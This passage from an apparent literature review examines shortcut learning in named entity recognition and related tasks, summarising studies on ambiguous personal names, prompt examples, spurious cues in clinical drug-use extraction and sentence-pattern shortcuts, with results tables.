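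*Familiarity* proposes a measure of how close the training types are to the test types, to make model comparisons fairer. To assess the token-label shortcut, we would also need to know which names the training data contains. A model trained on synthetic text with "disease" labels could have learned that "encephalopathy" usually starts a name, even if it was never trained on a sentence from NCBI-disease. Conversely, two datasets may share the type "disease" but have few disease names in common. Mention coverage and label consistency are therefore still worth calculating wherever the training data is public.

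### Names that resemble other things

A prompted model can also be misled by the spelling of a name that has no usual label. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real personal names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for instance, is one letter away from the mineral adamite. They removed any name that also belongs to something other than a person, then put the rest into short texts where the name could refer to a person or to something else, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site.

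They asked twelve language models to find personal information in these texts. The table gives recall for four of the models and for Flair, a fine-tuned tagger. The last column is for 200 popular American first names.

| Model | Like a place | Like an organisation | Like a mineral | All five kinds | Popular names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 65% | 58% | 86% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 68% | 47% | 81% | 99.3% |
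| GPT-5 | 87% | 59% | 12% | 72% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 67% | 10% | 69% | 98.1% |
| Flair | 93% | 83% | 41% | 83% | 96.5% |

Eleven of the twelve prompted models found at least 96% of the popular names but missed between 14% and 41% of the unusual ones. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, found about 87% of both and often produced names that were not in the text. Flair did better than most of the prompted models, so prompting doesn't solve this problem. The texts were meant to be ambiguous, so the low scores don't show that the models ignored context. A person who reads about "traces of Adomite" might well think of a substance. In a survey, 204 respondents recognised about two-thirds of a sample of names that the models often got wrong, and they also mistook 40% of well-known places, minerals and other non-human names for people.

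This test measures name regularity, which Kim and Kang studied with "COVID-19", and it can't measure the effect of label counts. A test of label counts would need sentences that clearly give a name a role other than its usual one, as in NRB. *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It compared traditional tools with prompted models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, on ambiguous names and concluded that the language models showed promise on names that depend on context. But it is a small pilot study that ran Gemini only once.

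### Associations created by the prompt

Pham and colleagues tried to improve recall by changing the prompt. When they added a hint that unusual phrases might be names, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall on mineral-like names stayed at 33%. Adding one example, in which "Italys" was a woman's name, raised it to 83% without increasing false positives. They wrote the example knowing what the test contained, so they regard the result as a rough upper limit. It still shows that a single example can change how a model labels thousands of other names.

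Examples in a prompt can mislead a model in the same way. *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* used a prompt in which "Apple" was an organisation and "Paris" a location. If we treat the prompt as a training set, each word has a label share of 100%. A model that copied these labels would wrongly label "Apple" in "Mr. Apple" as an organisation. Changing the label of "Apple" in the prompt to "person" and rerunning the same test sentences would show how much the model depends on that label.

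*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), distinguishes between biases a model already had and shortcuts it picks up from the examples in its prompt. If every example that mentions flowers is positive, a model may label a negative text about flowers as positive. Models also tend to repeat whichever label is most common in the examples. According to the survey, larger models are often more susceptible, possibly because they are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt. Most of the work it lists on misleading words concerns classification rather than information extraction, which includes NER.

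Even randomly chosen examples in a prompt can make a model more biased towards one label. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models from 2023 on natural language inference, including sentence pairs that share most of their words. When the first sentence did not entail the second, LLaMA-2-Chat 70B was right 40.7% of the time with instructions alone and 3.6% of the time with three examples. When the first sentence did entail the second, adding the examples raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 100%.

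With examples, the model answered "entailment" for almost every pair in this test. It may have relied more on shared words, or the examples may have made it prefer that answer in general. Asking it to reason before answering, with examples still in the prompt, raised its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs to 66.2%. GPT-4 scored at least 99% on these pairs either way, but it had more trouble with negation. Adding an irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3% with instructions alone, and from 83.9% to 49.7% with examples.

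### Drug use, alcohol and smoking in clinical notes

Words near the one being labelled can also mislead a model. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to extract drug use from the social history sections of hospital records. A model first found the phrase about drugs, then labelled the use as current, past, or absent/unknown. They measured the false-positive rate, the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model reported some.

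They tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Qwen-72B, and Med42, a medical version of Llama 3. The prompts contained instructions alone, three examples, or up to eight examples. One version warned the model not to infer one habit from another, and a second asked it to reason step by step. They also fine-tuned the smaller Llama on notes from the same corpus. The table divides the false-positive rates by whether the note recorded alcohol use or smoking.

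| Model and method | Alcohol use | No alcohol use | Smoking | No smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step by step | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |
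| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |
| Med42 70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 57.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 53.2% |

With instructions alone, the larger Llama wrongly reported drug use in 66.2% of the notes that recorded drinking. When Sakib and colleagues deleted the words about alcohol to test whether they caused these errors, the rate fell to 55.2%. This confirms a causal effect, but it accounts for only 11 points of a 37-point gap. Many of the notes also recorded smoking, and those words were not deleted. Notes about drinkers may differ in other ways too.

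Every method reduced false positives, though mostly by making the model more cautious about labelling drug use in general. Adding three examples to the prompt lowered the false-positive rate by about 18 percentage points in notes with alcohol use and 17 in the others, leaving the gap almost unchanged. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap to 27 points, but recorded alcohol use then multiplied the odds of a false positive by about 7, compared with about 5 with instructions alone. Fine-tuning the smaller model reduced this factor from about 4.6 to 3.5. These ratios are rough because the percentages imply only 145 notes with alcohol use and 222 without. The false-positive rates also don't measure whether greater caution made the model miss more real drug use.

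Qwen-72B had the same false-positive rate whether or not a note recorded smoking, so something else must have caused its many errors. When the larger Llama was given only instructions, its false-positive rate among patients who drank was 71% for men and 54% for women, which suggests that it also used gender as a cue.

This shortcut differs from relying on a token's label count. In the earlier formula, "drug" is the word being labelled (*w*) and "alcohol" is part of its context (*c*). A model that relied on the label count of "drug" would give it the same status in every note, whereas Llama's answer changed with the surrounding words. Correcting the label counts for "drug" would therefore not solve the problem, and training a model to rely more on context could make it worse. The study's last step also differs from sequence labelling because the model picks one answer from a list instead of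 labelling each word.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, three of the same researchers (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) later tried correcting Llama 3.1 8B's answers without retraining it. Their method tracks which answer the model favours at successive layers. If the preference grows stronger, the method reinforces it. If a preference for "yes" fails to grow, the method pushes against it, and if early and late layers favour different answers, it changes nothing. On the drug-use notes, this corrected 79% of the errors and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. Deleting mentions of alcohol or smoking changed 31.7% of the model's answers without the correction and 16.8% with it.

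In the later study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama had to decide from hospital discharge summaries which of 16 diseases a patient had. A step-by-step prompt corrected 36% of its errors but made 47.5% of its correct answers wrong. This doesn't contradict the gains with the larger model, which was tested on a different task, but it shows that they may not carry over.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

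Models can also use a sentence's grammar as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To study this, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on facts such as the country a city belongs to. Each kind of fact always came in its own sentence pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern, but only 40% to 51% in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. Replacing key words in the usual pattern with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models made little use of what those words meant. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was no more robust than the smallest.

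Some of the drop may reflect reasonable answers rather than errors. The prompts use deliberately vague wording, such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another, so that only the pattern indicates which fact to give. With the wrong pattern, a city's country may no longer be the only reasonable answer.

The evidence for models without this special training is mixed. Shaib and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when the prompt used a sentence pattern from another task. Given the same kind of prompt, Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on the tweets with either pattern, and its accuracy on natural language inference fell only from 84% to 81%. These tasks have one answer per text. The closest parallel in NER is the fixed layout of the sports results in CoNLL-2003.
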